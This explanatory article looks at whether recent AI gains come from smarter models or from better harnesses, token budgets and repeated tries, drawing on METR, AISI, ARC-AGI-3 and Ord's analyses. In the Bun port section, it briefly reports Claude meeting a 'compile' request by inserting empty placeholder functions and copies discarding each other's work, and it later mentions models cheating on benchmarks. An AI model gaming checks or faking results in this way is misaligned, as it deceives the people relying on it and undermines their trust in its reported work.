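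A falling hazard might mean that a model that has not failed in the early hours has found a sound approach, or that it corrects its mistakes. But the hazard can also seem to fall when it is constant within every task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for a model, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The model completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, that would imply a success rate of 8% on eight-hour tasks, but the model completes 36% of them, nearly all from the easy half.

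Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves METR publishes cannot rule it out, and proposes a test using repeated runs. If the hazard is constant within each task, a model should succeed in both of two runs at a four-hour task exactly as often as it succeeds in a single run at an eight-hour task, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes at four hours should be rarer than one at eight.

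In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in METR's first dataset, the results pointed to a rising hazard, as one would expect if mistakes compound. In the newer dataset, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Difficulty might also grow faster than human working time, which would look like a rising hazard in the data. A direct test would give models the same task cut to several different lengths. The preprint is new, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics, though Zhao says he checked the proofs.

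### What a larger token budget buys

A persistent model is useful only if someone pays for it to keep working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how raising the token limit affects performance on hacking exercises. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the limit doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average.

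Steady gains from doubling the number of tokens eventually require a very large number of them. If each doubling adds five percentage points to the success rate, going from 20% to 60% takes eight doublings, or 256 times as many tokens. AISI also describes a point after which each success takes more tokens, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

Newer models make better use of a large token budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

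Some of that increase comes from no longer stopping the model too soon. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing extra compute spent on the same task with the extra compute a larger task needs, since a company may be paying more only because its jobs are bigger.

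Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the test used only twelve of the problems. On HealthBench, which compares answers to medical questions with doctors' criteria, 625 times the usual budget added 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an exploit, which it can't do with a medical opinion.

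### Fifty tries at the same problem

Instead of letting a model continue, its owner can start again. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

This is a large gain for a model that nearly always fails, but it requires someone to recognise the successful try. An owner who can't tell which answers are right and picks one at random still has a 5% chance of choosing a right one. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and the same wrong answer 20% of the time.

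The tries also have to be independent. A 5% success rate on a benchmark may mean that the model has a 10% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest. Fifty tries would then solve about 50% of the problems, almost all of them from the first half. If the model always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the others, fifty tries still solve only 5%. METR's data show some of this pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

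In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an older open model many tries at real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one try and 56% with 250, with automated tests identifying the correct programs. On problems without such tests, the researchers chose answers by voting or with another model, and extra tries stopped helping after a few hundred.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them produced a correct answer.

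| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 63% | 65% |

The gain is largest on HealthBench, but it is also hardest to use there, because a patient with ten different answers can't tell which one doctors would prefer. Models sometimes reached a good answer on this benchmark and then replaced it with a worse one. In a direct test of the value of recognizing a correct answer, models could submit several answers within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they didn't.

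Answers in programming and mathematics can be checked more reliably, but splitting the budget into ten short runs helps little. These problems need long chains of work, and a tenth of the budget may be too little to make progress. On FrontierMath, the newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. On all five benchmarks, later models gained less from splitting the budget than earlier ones did, mostly because they already get further in a single run.

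### Speed and Amdahl's law

An AI model can read and write much faster than a person, and its owner can run it on faster chips. The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 why making one part of a job faster has limited value. If a share w of the job can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times as fast, the speedup for the whole job is:

speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Researchers on a ten-month project might spend eight months thinking and two months waiting for experiments. If they thought ten times as fast, they would finish the project 3.6 times as fast. If they thought a hundred times as fast, they would finish it 4.8 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed fivefold, because they would still wait two months for experiments even if the thinking took no time.

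Extra copies face the same limit if each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Ten thousand copies can't make a cell culture grow faster. Better reasoning can raise the limit, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. If the project needed only one month of experiments, the maximum speedup would be tenfold instead of fivefold.

It may soon be possible to run many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents simultaneously, each using a frontier model.

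### Porting Bun to Rust

One software project shows what many copies can do when the conditions are right. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate all of it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that a small team would have needed a year. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, which ran up to 64 copies of Claude at a time.

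Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent. But Willison (2026), a programmer, found an unreleased version of Bun in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer, which supports Sumner's claim that the Rust port is in use.

When Claude ported Bun to Rust, it wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. The port added about a million lines, which would have taken 13 hours at that speed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first draft took about two days, and none of it worked. Copies of Claude then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Roughly the last six days went into making Bun's tests pass on Windows, macOS and Linux. If Claude had written the draft instantly, the project would still have taken about nine days.

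The copies also interfered with each other's work. Some set aside or discarded changes that others were still working on, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. A single slow search could freeze the shared disk for minutes. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude met the request by replacing some functions with empty placeholders. He dealt with problems like these by changing the instructions, and he gave every piece of code to two further copies whose only job was to find faults in it.

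Bun was unusually well suited to being rewritten by many copies of a model. The old program already specified what the new one should do, and different copies could work on its 1,448 files. The existing tests made about a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so they could be used to check whether the new program was correct. A scientist with an unsolved problem usually has none of these advantages.

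### Can any of this replace intelligence per query?

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that speed alone would not produce greater intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. In the formula for repeated tries, the dog's chance of proving a theorem is zero on each try, so it stays zero however many tries the dog gets.

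Language models usually have some chance, even if it is tiny, of writing down the right idea. How useful that chance is depends on when someone can check the result. Suppose a proof needs ten separate insights, and a model has a 1% chance of finding each. If nobody can tell whether an attempt is right until the proof is complete, the chance per try is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. No feasible number of copies could make up for that. But if a checker can confirm each insight as it comes, the model needs about 100 tries for each and 1,000 in total, which takes little compute. A model that is far from smart enough to produce the proof in one go could still find it this way.

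Results in board games are easy to check, because a program can apply the rules and determine who has won. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AI players for the game of Hex and varied how far they searched ahead before each move. He found that ten times as much training compute could consistently replace about fifteen times as much inference compute without loss of playing strength. Within the range he tested, a weaker player with more time could therefore match a stronger one.

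Language models can also make up for smaller size with more inference compute, but how well this works depends on the difficulty of the problem. In a 2024 study of mathematics problems, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a small model with extra inference compute could beat a model 14 times its size on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, it was better to spend the compute on a larger model. This is what we would expect from Vinge's argument, since extra attempts add little when the small model has almost no chance of succeeding on each one.

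Ord estimates that it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that he used a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. Epoch AI advises caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, the chart has few points, and a better training method more than doubled the slope in another study.

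Someone has to pay for inference compute with every use, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users. Ord therefore expects progress based on longer thinking to leave users with a lasting expense. Epoch AI agrees that the first systems to reach a new ability may be costly, but estimates that the cost of any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost despite a higher price per token. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found rapid price declines in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

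At that rate, a task that needs 20 times the normal budget today would fit within the normal budget in 16 to 22 months. Extra inference compute mostly gives early access to what later models will do cheaply. The trend may be less favourable than it looks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Prices for the best models could also rise for a while if demand outgrows the supply of chips, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes as likely if current trends continue.

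Much of the fall in cost comes from better models, which reach the same answer with fewer tokens. AISI tested models on short hacking exercises that would take a person up to 12 hours. It reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest ones with only 2.5 million tokens. Earlier models had needed far larger budgets to solve some of the exercises, because the extra tokens made up for their weaker ability.

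## How can researchers tell a smarter model from a better-used one?

Developers often change the harness and the token budget when they release a new model, then publish the combined result. OpenAI did this when it launched Astra, listing Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8% and mentioning the change of harness only in a footnote. To find out how much of that 92-point gain came from a better model, researchers need tests that change only one thing at a time.

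### Crossing models with harnesses

The most informative design is a crossing, in which researchers run every model in every harness, preferably at several token budgets. Statisticians describe the resulting scores with this equation:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The interaction is what a particular pairing of model and harness adds or loses beyond their separate effects. For example, a harness that saves notes may help a model that takes good notes much more than one that takes bad notes. Noise is the variation between identical runs, so researchers need to run each pairing several times. According to TNW, OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the run, the harness and the version of the model.

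ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The best effort level beat the worst by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only 3 points in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there were already close to 100%. A study that used only one harness would have reached the wrong general conclusion about how much effort matters. The runs cost about $360,000 for this one model, which helps explain why researchers rarely test every combination.

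Cheaper tests let researchers try more combinations of models and harnesses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Two studies from 2026, Starace's on GAIA and Lehmann and Vahdati's on harnesses that models build, also tested combinations of models and harnesses. In both, the effect of a harness depended on the model, so neither study could give a single figure for how much a harness helps.

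A less expensive option is to give an old model the new harness. If the old model catches up with the new one, the harness is enough to explain the gain. OpenAI ran this kind of test on Sol in July 2026. The memory features helped Sol a great deal, but it remained far behind Astra.

Transcripts alone can't reliably show why a model failed, because a model that has lost its memory and one that reasons badly can leave very similar transcripts. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two earlier models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why they failed. When OpenAI's researchers read Sol's attempts, they thought at first that the model "didn't appear too bright". They traced much of its confusion to the harness only after looking more closely. To distinguish the two causes, researchers need to change the harness and run the test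 again.

### Dividing one gain between model and harness

Sol and Astra can serve as a worked example, but one of the four scores, Sol's with the memory features, has to be estimated. OpenAI tested the features on the public games, where they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, but the other three scores come from the semi-private games. Sol would score 26% on the semi-private games if the features multiplied its odds by the same factor as on the public ones, and 33% if they added the same number of points. The example uses 30%, which is between these two estimates.

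| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) | 22.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 54.9 points | 69.9 points | |

There are two routes from 7.8% to 99.9%. Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 37.2. Changing the harness first adds 22.2 points, and then changing the model adds 69.9. The model therefore accounts for 60% of the gain on the first route and 76% on the second. Averaging the two gives the model 68% and the harness 32%. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this kind of averaging in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Adding the token budget as a third factor would require eight scores and six routes.

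The two routes give different results because the model and the harness interact. Suppose a field grows from 10 by 10 metres to 20 by 20. It gains 300 square metres: 100 from the extra length alone, 100 from the extra width alone, and 100 that exist only because both sides grew. No measurement of the field can assign that last 100 to one side. In the ARC-AGI-3 example, changing the model alone adds 54.9 points and changing the harness alone adds 22.2. The other 15.0 points appear only when both change, and Shapley's method splits them equally between the two.

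The answer also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the step from 50% to 60% equals the step from 89% to 99%. On a log-odds scale, which Epoch AI's capability index effectively uses, the second step is about six times as large.

| Scale | Model's share if the model changes first | Model's share if the harness changes first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 60% | 76% | 68% |
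| Logarithm of the score | 82% | 47% | 64% |
| Log-odds | 32% | 83% | 57% |

The scale even determines which model the adapter helped more. Astra gained more points, 37 against Sol's 22. But Sol's score grew by a larger factor, 3.8 against Astra's 1.6. In odds, Astra again gained more, with an increase by a factor of 594 against Sol's 5.

Points are useful for measuring how much more of the benchmark a system can now complete. Log-odds are better for estimating underlying ability, since a maximum score forces the best systems' scores close together. But near 100%, log-odds are very sensitive to small differences in score. ARC Prize's *Results* gives Astra's best score as 99.95%, and using that figure instead of 99.9% doubles the odds. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many moves a system needs, so they are not really probabilities of success, and applying log-odds to them is a convenience.

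The estimated score matters less than these choices. If it were 26% or 33% instead of 30%, the model's average share would still be between 66% and 70% in points, and between 57% and 58% in log-odds. The summary method makes a larger difference. Many crossing studies report the share of variance that each factor explains, and by that method the model's share from the same four scores is 81%, because variance squares each effect and so increases the larger one's share. The result also depends on which systems the researchers include. Adding a very old model would raise the model's share, and adding a harness with no memory would raise the harness's share.

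The firmest result is therefore that Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the same harness. A statement such as "68% of the gain came from the model" means little without the scale and the method behind it.

### Comparing whole curves

A single score shows how well a model does at one budget. Researchers can learn more by testing each model at many budgets and plotting its success rate against the inference compute it used. A simple formula for such a curve is:

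success = P × C^b / (C^b + C₀^b)

C is the budget, and P is the plateau, the success rate that the model approaches but never passes. C₀ is the budget at which it reaches half of that plateau, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. In the imaginary example below, the old model has a plateau of 60%, a steepness of 1 and a C₀ of one million tokens. Each new model improves on it in one respect.

| Budget in tokens | Old model | Shifted curve (C₀ = 100,000) | Steeper curve (b = 2) | Higher plateau (P = 90%) |
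| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 5% | 30% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 million | 30% | 55% | 30% | 45% |
| 10 million | 55% | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| 100 million | 59% | 60% | 60% | 89% |

On a test with a budget of one million tokens, the shifted model would rank first. With ten million, the model with the higher plateau would lead by 23 points, and the shifted and steeper models would be indistinguishable.

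A shifted curve means that the model gets the same results with a tenth of the tokens. It may reason better or may only have learned to write less. A steeper curve means that success rises faster with extra budget, as we would expect from a more persistent model. A higher plateau is the best evidence of a smarter model, because the model solves problems that its predecessor could not solve at any budget. But the harness can also cause a plateau. If the harness deletes old turns, a model may stop benefiting from more tokens because it keeps forgetting what it has learned. Both models therefore need to run in the same harness.

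OpenAI's launch results for Astra include the first points on two such curves. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, while Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved 96% within four attempts, so there must be many tasks it rarely or never solves.

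Sol gained 6.4 points each time the number of attempts doubled. If that continued, it would need about 32 attempts to match Astra's score on its first. If Sol's score levels off below 88%, no number of attempts would be enough, and Astra's advantage would be a higher plateau. Two measurements per model are too few to tell which is true, but a few hundred attempts per task would probably be enough.

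### Answering in a single pass

Researchers can also remove nearly everything that counts as use by forbidding tools and chain of thought and making the model answer immediately. The model can still compute inside its layers, but it can't write down an intermediate result and read it back.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tested models this way on fairly easy mathematics problems. He used METR's method to convert the results into time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving problems that would take a good secondary-school competitor about three and a half minutes, and this horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are the least reliable part, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them instead of timing people.

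An improvement on this test can't come from longer thinking, better tools or a harness that keeps a model working for days. Training data may still raise the score, since a model that has seen thousands of similar problems may recall a shortcut. The score also depends partly on elicitation. Greenblatt found that recent models do better when the prompt repeats the problem several times, apparently because the extra text gives them more room to compute before they have to answer.

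A single-pass test can also miss real improvement, since a model may get much better at planning a long proof without getting better at sums it has to do without writing out the steps. Intelligence per query allows a fixed amount of thinking, so a fairer test would give every model the same modest number of tokens and no tools. Single-pass scores are most useful as a check, because if they rise along with scores on longer tasks, better harnesses can't be the whole explanation.

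In ARC-AGI-3, Astra still wrote visible notes between moves when its reasoning effort was set to "none", and it could reason in those notes. Turning a model's reasoning effort down to "none" is therefore not the same as a single-pass test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

None of these designs puts a better harness and a better-trained model in the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced compute-equivalent gain for this purpose. It is the extra training compute that would have bought the same improvement. The researcher measures a model trained with compute C, adds the enhancement and measures it again. The next step is to find out how much training compute, C′, a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score:

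compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Prompting the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, raised its score on some mathematics tests by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting on those tests was therefore about 9.

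Sometimes an enhancement raises a model's score to a level between those of two model sizes, so researchers have to interpolate to find the equivalent increase in training compute. In one study of mathematics problems, using 200 times as much training compute raised the score by 20 points. The study also used a model to pick the best solution, and training that model to check every step instead of only the final answer raised the score by 8 points. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, this 8-point gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

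Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training they needed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, but running them could take much more compute. One method that generated 100 solutions and submitted the most promising had a gain of more than 26 but used 200 times as much inference compute, which the gain doesn't take into account.

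The measure works badly in several situations. A high value may mean only that extra training does little for that test. Under the straight-line assumption, one combination of extra training and majority voting had a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of their such estimates as implausibly high. The gain can also change with model size, and the gains of two enhancements probably don't multiply when a developer combines them. If a model can't do a task at all without the harness, because the task involves running code or browsing the web, no amount of training compute would match the improvement, so the measure is meaningless.

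Even a reliable gain of 20 wouldn't make a system equivalent to a model with 20 times the training. Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator, did better on arithmetic and factual questions than a model trained with 20 times as much compute, but it showed no significant improvement at translation. More training compute usually helps with nearly everything, so testing an enhancement on tasks it wasn't designed for is a good way to tell a smarter model from a better-used one.

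Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate the compute-equivalent gain of its adapter on ARC-AGI-3. The calculation would require a series of models that differ only in training compute, but Sol and Astra also differ in many other ways.

### What can distort the comparison

Developers train models for particular harnesses, so giving every model the same harness can favor some over others. OpenAI's models learn to work with their earlier reasoning still in view, because ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, preserve it. The Standard harness therefore put Sol in a situation it had not been trained for. Some of the adapter's effect may come from removing this handicap, and a model that had learned to rely on visible notes might gain much less.

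Using each developer's preferred harness creates the opposite problem, because the harness then changes whenever the model does. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes François Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3. He excludes harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allows general settings that every customer can use. He admits that different settings create "a potential parity issue" between companies, but accepts this as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but comparisons between companies still can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Models that score near the maximum are also hard to tell apart. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed six models above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, so a new experiment testing each of those models in each harness would find almost no model effect in a good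 harness, however much their abilities differ.

The older model is often tested less carefully. OpenAI tested Astra and the older Sol on 20 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported success rates of 39.0% and 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the benchmark's 300-turn limit had held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Using that figure reduces Astra's advantage from sevenfold to 3.4-fold. TNW reports that the higher score used a reasoning effort level that OpenAI does not sell for Sol, so the fairer number depends on whether researchers are comparing models or products. Researchers can reduce the problem by spending equal time on prompts and settings for each model, and by checking how many failures came from running out of turns.

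Contamination is harder to detect with a crossing. A newer model has usually trained on more recent text, which may include the benchmark's questions or discussions of them. If so, it will do better in every harness and at every budget, as a smarter model would. The best defence is to use new questions. OpenAI built its test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months because models might have seen those in the older ExploitBench. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, and both scored far lower on the recent vulnerabilities. The drop fits contamination, but it could also mean that the new tasks are harder, and OpenAI notes that some of them may be impossible under the test's conditions. Astra still scored higher than Sol on the new test.

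Cheating can also look like intelligence, and its effect may be large, as METR's (2026) widely differing time horizons for Sol showed. A harness with more tools gives a model more ways to reach the answer without doing the task. Researchers who test each model with each harness would mistake this cheating for an interaction between a clever model and a powerful harness, unless someone reads the transcripts.

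### Where the model ends

All of these designs depend on separating the model from how it is used, but a technique can move from one side to the other. In 2022, users got a chain of thought by writing a better prompt, and in 2023 Davidson and colleagues listed it as an enhancement to an existing model. Developers now train models to reason this way without being asked, so the behaviour counts as part of the model.

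Persistence is also moving from the harness into the model. Suppose an older model stops working on a problem after an hour, and a harness keeps it going by prompting it to check its work and try another approach. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the next model to do this on its own. Both systems may solve the same problem in the same number of steps, but researchers who tested every model with every harness would attribute the success to the harness in the first case and to the model in the second. If the developer did this with every useful harness feature, the measured effect of harnesses would shrink to zero, even though the systems still depended on the same techniques.

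Researchers commonly count everything stored in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as the model and everything else as use. The worked example with Sol and Astra does this. Davidson and colleagues instead treat most training after pretraining as an enhancement, which is close to Pachocki's view that later techniques make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced. By that definition, part of the 68% that the example attributes to the model would count as better use. OpenAI could find out how much by putting Sol's base model through Astra's post-training and running the result in both harnesses.

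## Have recent gains come from smarter models or from better use of them?

Nobody seems to have published the result of applying a new model's post-training to an old base model, so the evidence has to come from the historical record. OpenAI's record is useful because its base models hardly improved at prediction for almost three years and then improved quickly, while the company worked on post-training throughout.

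### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar prediction error, but the finished models differ widely in capability. GPT-4 scores 126.2 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5.2, released 33 months later, scores 152.0, about 26 points higher, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. thezvi infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

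If the error scores are right, it is hard to avoid concluding that the gain came almost entirely from post-training. But the change of tokeniser may have hidden some progress in the underlying model. If the newer tokeniser needs 5% fewer tokens, the hidden progress would be more than half the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. "Almost entirely" would then be too strong, though post-training would probably still account for most of the gain.

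In early 2025 OpenAI already had a base model, GPT-4.5's, that predicted text better than GPT-5.2's, so the flat stretch in error reflects the models it chose to release rather than the best it could train. A smaller base model with the same error takes less compute to run, which makes long chains of thought and large amounts of reinforcement learning more practical. Pretraining could therefore have contributed to recent gains by making base models smaller, even if their error didn't fall. A plot of error against training compute would help show whether it did.

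Post-training also fits the timing of recent gains. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus on reinforcement learning. In *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* (April 2025), OpenAI likewise credited part of its progress to scaling up reinforcement learning.

Microsoft AI (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tracked its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 over thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, and the model's success rate on a single attempt kept rising in competition mathematics, difficult programming problems and SWE-bench Verified. Pretraining can't explain the rise because it was already over. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers, can't explain it either, because Microsoft didn't use it. But models often learn to write longer chains of thought during reinforcement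 learning, so part of the rise may come from using more tokens per answer.

### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate these two effects. He needed a reasoning model and the model its developer had built it from, so he chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was the starting point for 3.7.

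Ord plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points formed a nearly straight line. The older model's score fell a little below the line. He treats that gap as the benefit of reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length, and the rest of the improvement, along the line, as the benefit of longer reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
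| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's, and each answer cost about 30 times as much.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to each source. They measured what reinforcement learning had added by using Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off. Even in that mode, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, doubling the output length adds nearly 6 points, about as much as the whole gain at a fixed length, so Ord was right to correct for length.

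Ord's percentages still depend on the order in which he makes the changes, as the shares for Sol and Astra did. The older model had not learned to make good use of a chain of thought 30 times as long. If the extra tokens would have added nothing to its score, reinforcement learning contributes 6 points when it is added before them but all 34 when it is added after. Shapley's averaging method then gives it 20 of the 34 points, or 59%, compared with 18% under Ord's method. Ord's figure is the better guide to how much of the improvement users have to keep paying for, but a poor guide to how much the model learned. Both figures also rest on a single pair of models from one company, and Ord would like to see the analysis extended to later generations.

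Redwood Research argues in reply that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. Suppose a person charges $50 an hour, one model does one-hour tasks for $5 each, and its successor does ten-hour tasks for $50 each. The cost per task has grown tenfold, but both models cost a tenth of what the person would. Redwood counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending a larger fraction of the human cost. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not, with gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. Its charts only illustrate the idea, using invented data. A reader suggested checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than time horizons.

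This reply is a good reason not to apply Ord's percentages to newer systems that take on much larger jobs. It doesn't weaken his estimates for Sonnet 3.7, since both models answered the same questions. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on LessWrong, argues that progress could continue for some time even if each equal gain takes ten times the resources, because resources should grow tenfold roughly every 1.6 years.

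### The fall in prediction error in 2026

The prediction error of OpenAI's base models fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. The faster decline doesn't depend on the unreleased internal model, which has the lowest error, because Cotra and Denain excluded it from their fit.

GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven months after GPT-5.2, with a base model whose error was lower by roughly 0.09, and it scores about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That is about 16 points a year, up from about 9 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so capability growth sped up by much less than sevenfold. If post-training had kept adding 9 points a year, it would account for 5 or 6 of Sol's 9 points, leaving 3 or 4 for better pretraining. But each model's score is uncertain by about three points or more in either direction, and better pretraining may also make post-training more effective. The calculation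 therefore suggests only that better pretraining added to the gains from post-training and did not replace them.

### OpenAI's open mathematics problems

Research mathematics offers a closer comparison, because the same company asked similar questions before and after changing models, and nobody had published the answers for a model to memorise. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year when, in Pachocki's words, it "upgraded to a model of log-perplexity ~0.76". Groundbreaking results then began to arrive one after another in a Slack thread.

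It was still not a controlled experiment, because OpenAI applies post-training to each new base model and may also have changed the prompts, the harness, the thinking time or the choice of problems. The company doesn't appear to have published how often its earlier models succeeded or how long they worked on each problem. Pachocki's account can support the claim that the new system was much better at mathematics, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

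There are also signs that AI's ability was growing before the upgrade. Alberto writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that by the end of 2025 AI could already win gold at the Olympiad and solve a lesser-known open problem. Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI says in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* that ChatGPT and internal models had produced more than ten new results worth publishing. In May 2026 an internal model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.

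The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* argues that, without a control, this last result doesn't show progress, because OpenAI may have tried many problems until one worked or found a better way to ask. A mathematician then got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. GPT-5.5's base model predicts only about as well as GPT-4.5's did in early 2025, so pretraining of that quality was enough once OpenAI had added newer post-training. However, the mathematician already knew that the conjecture was false, which the original researchers did not.

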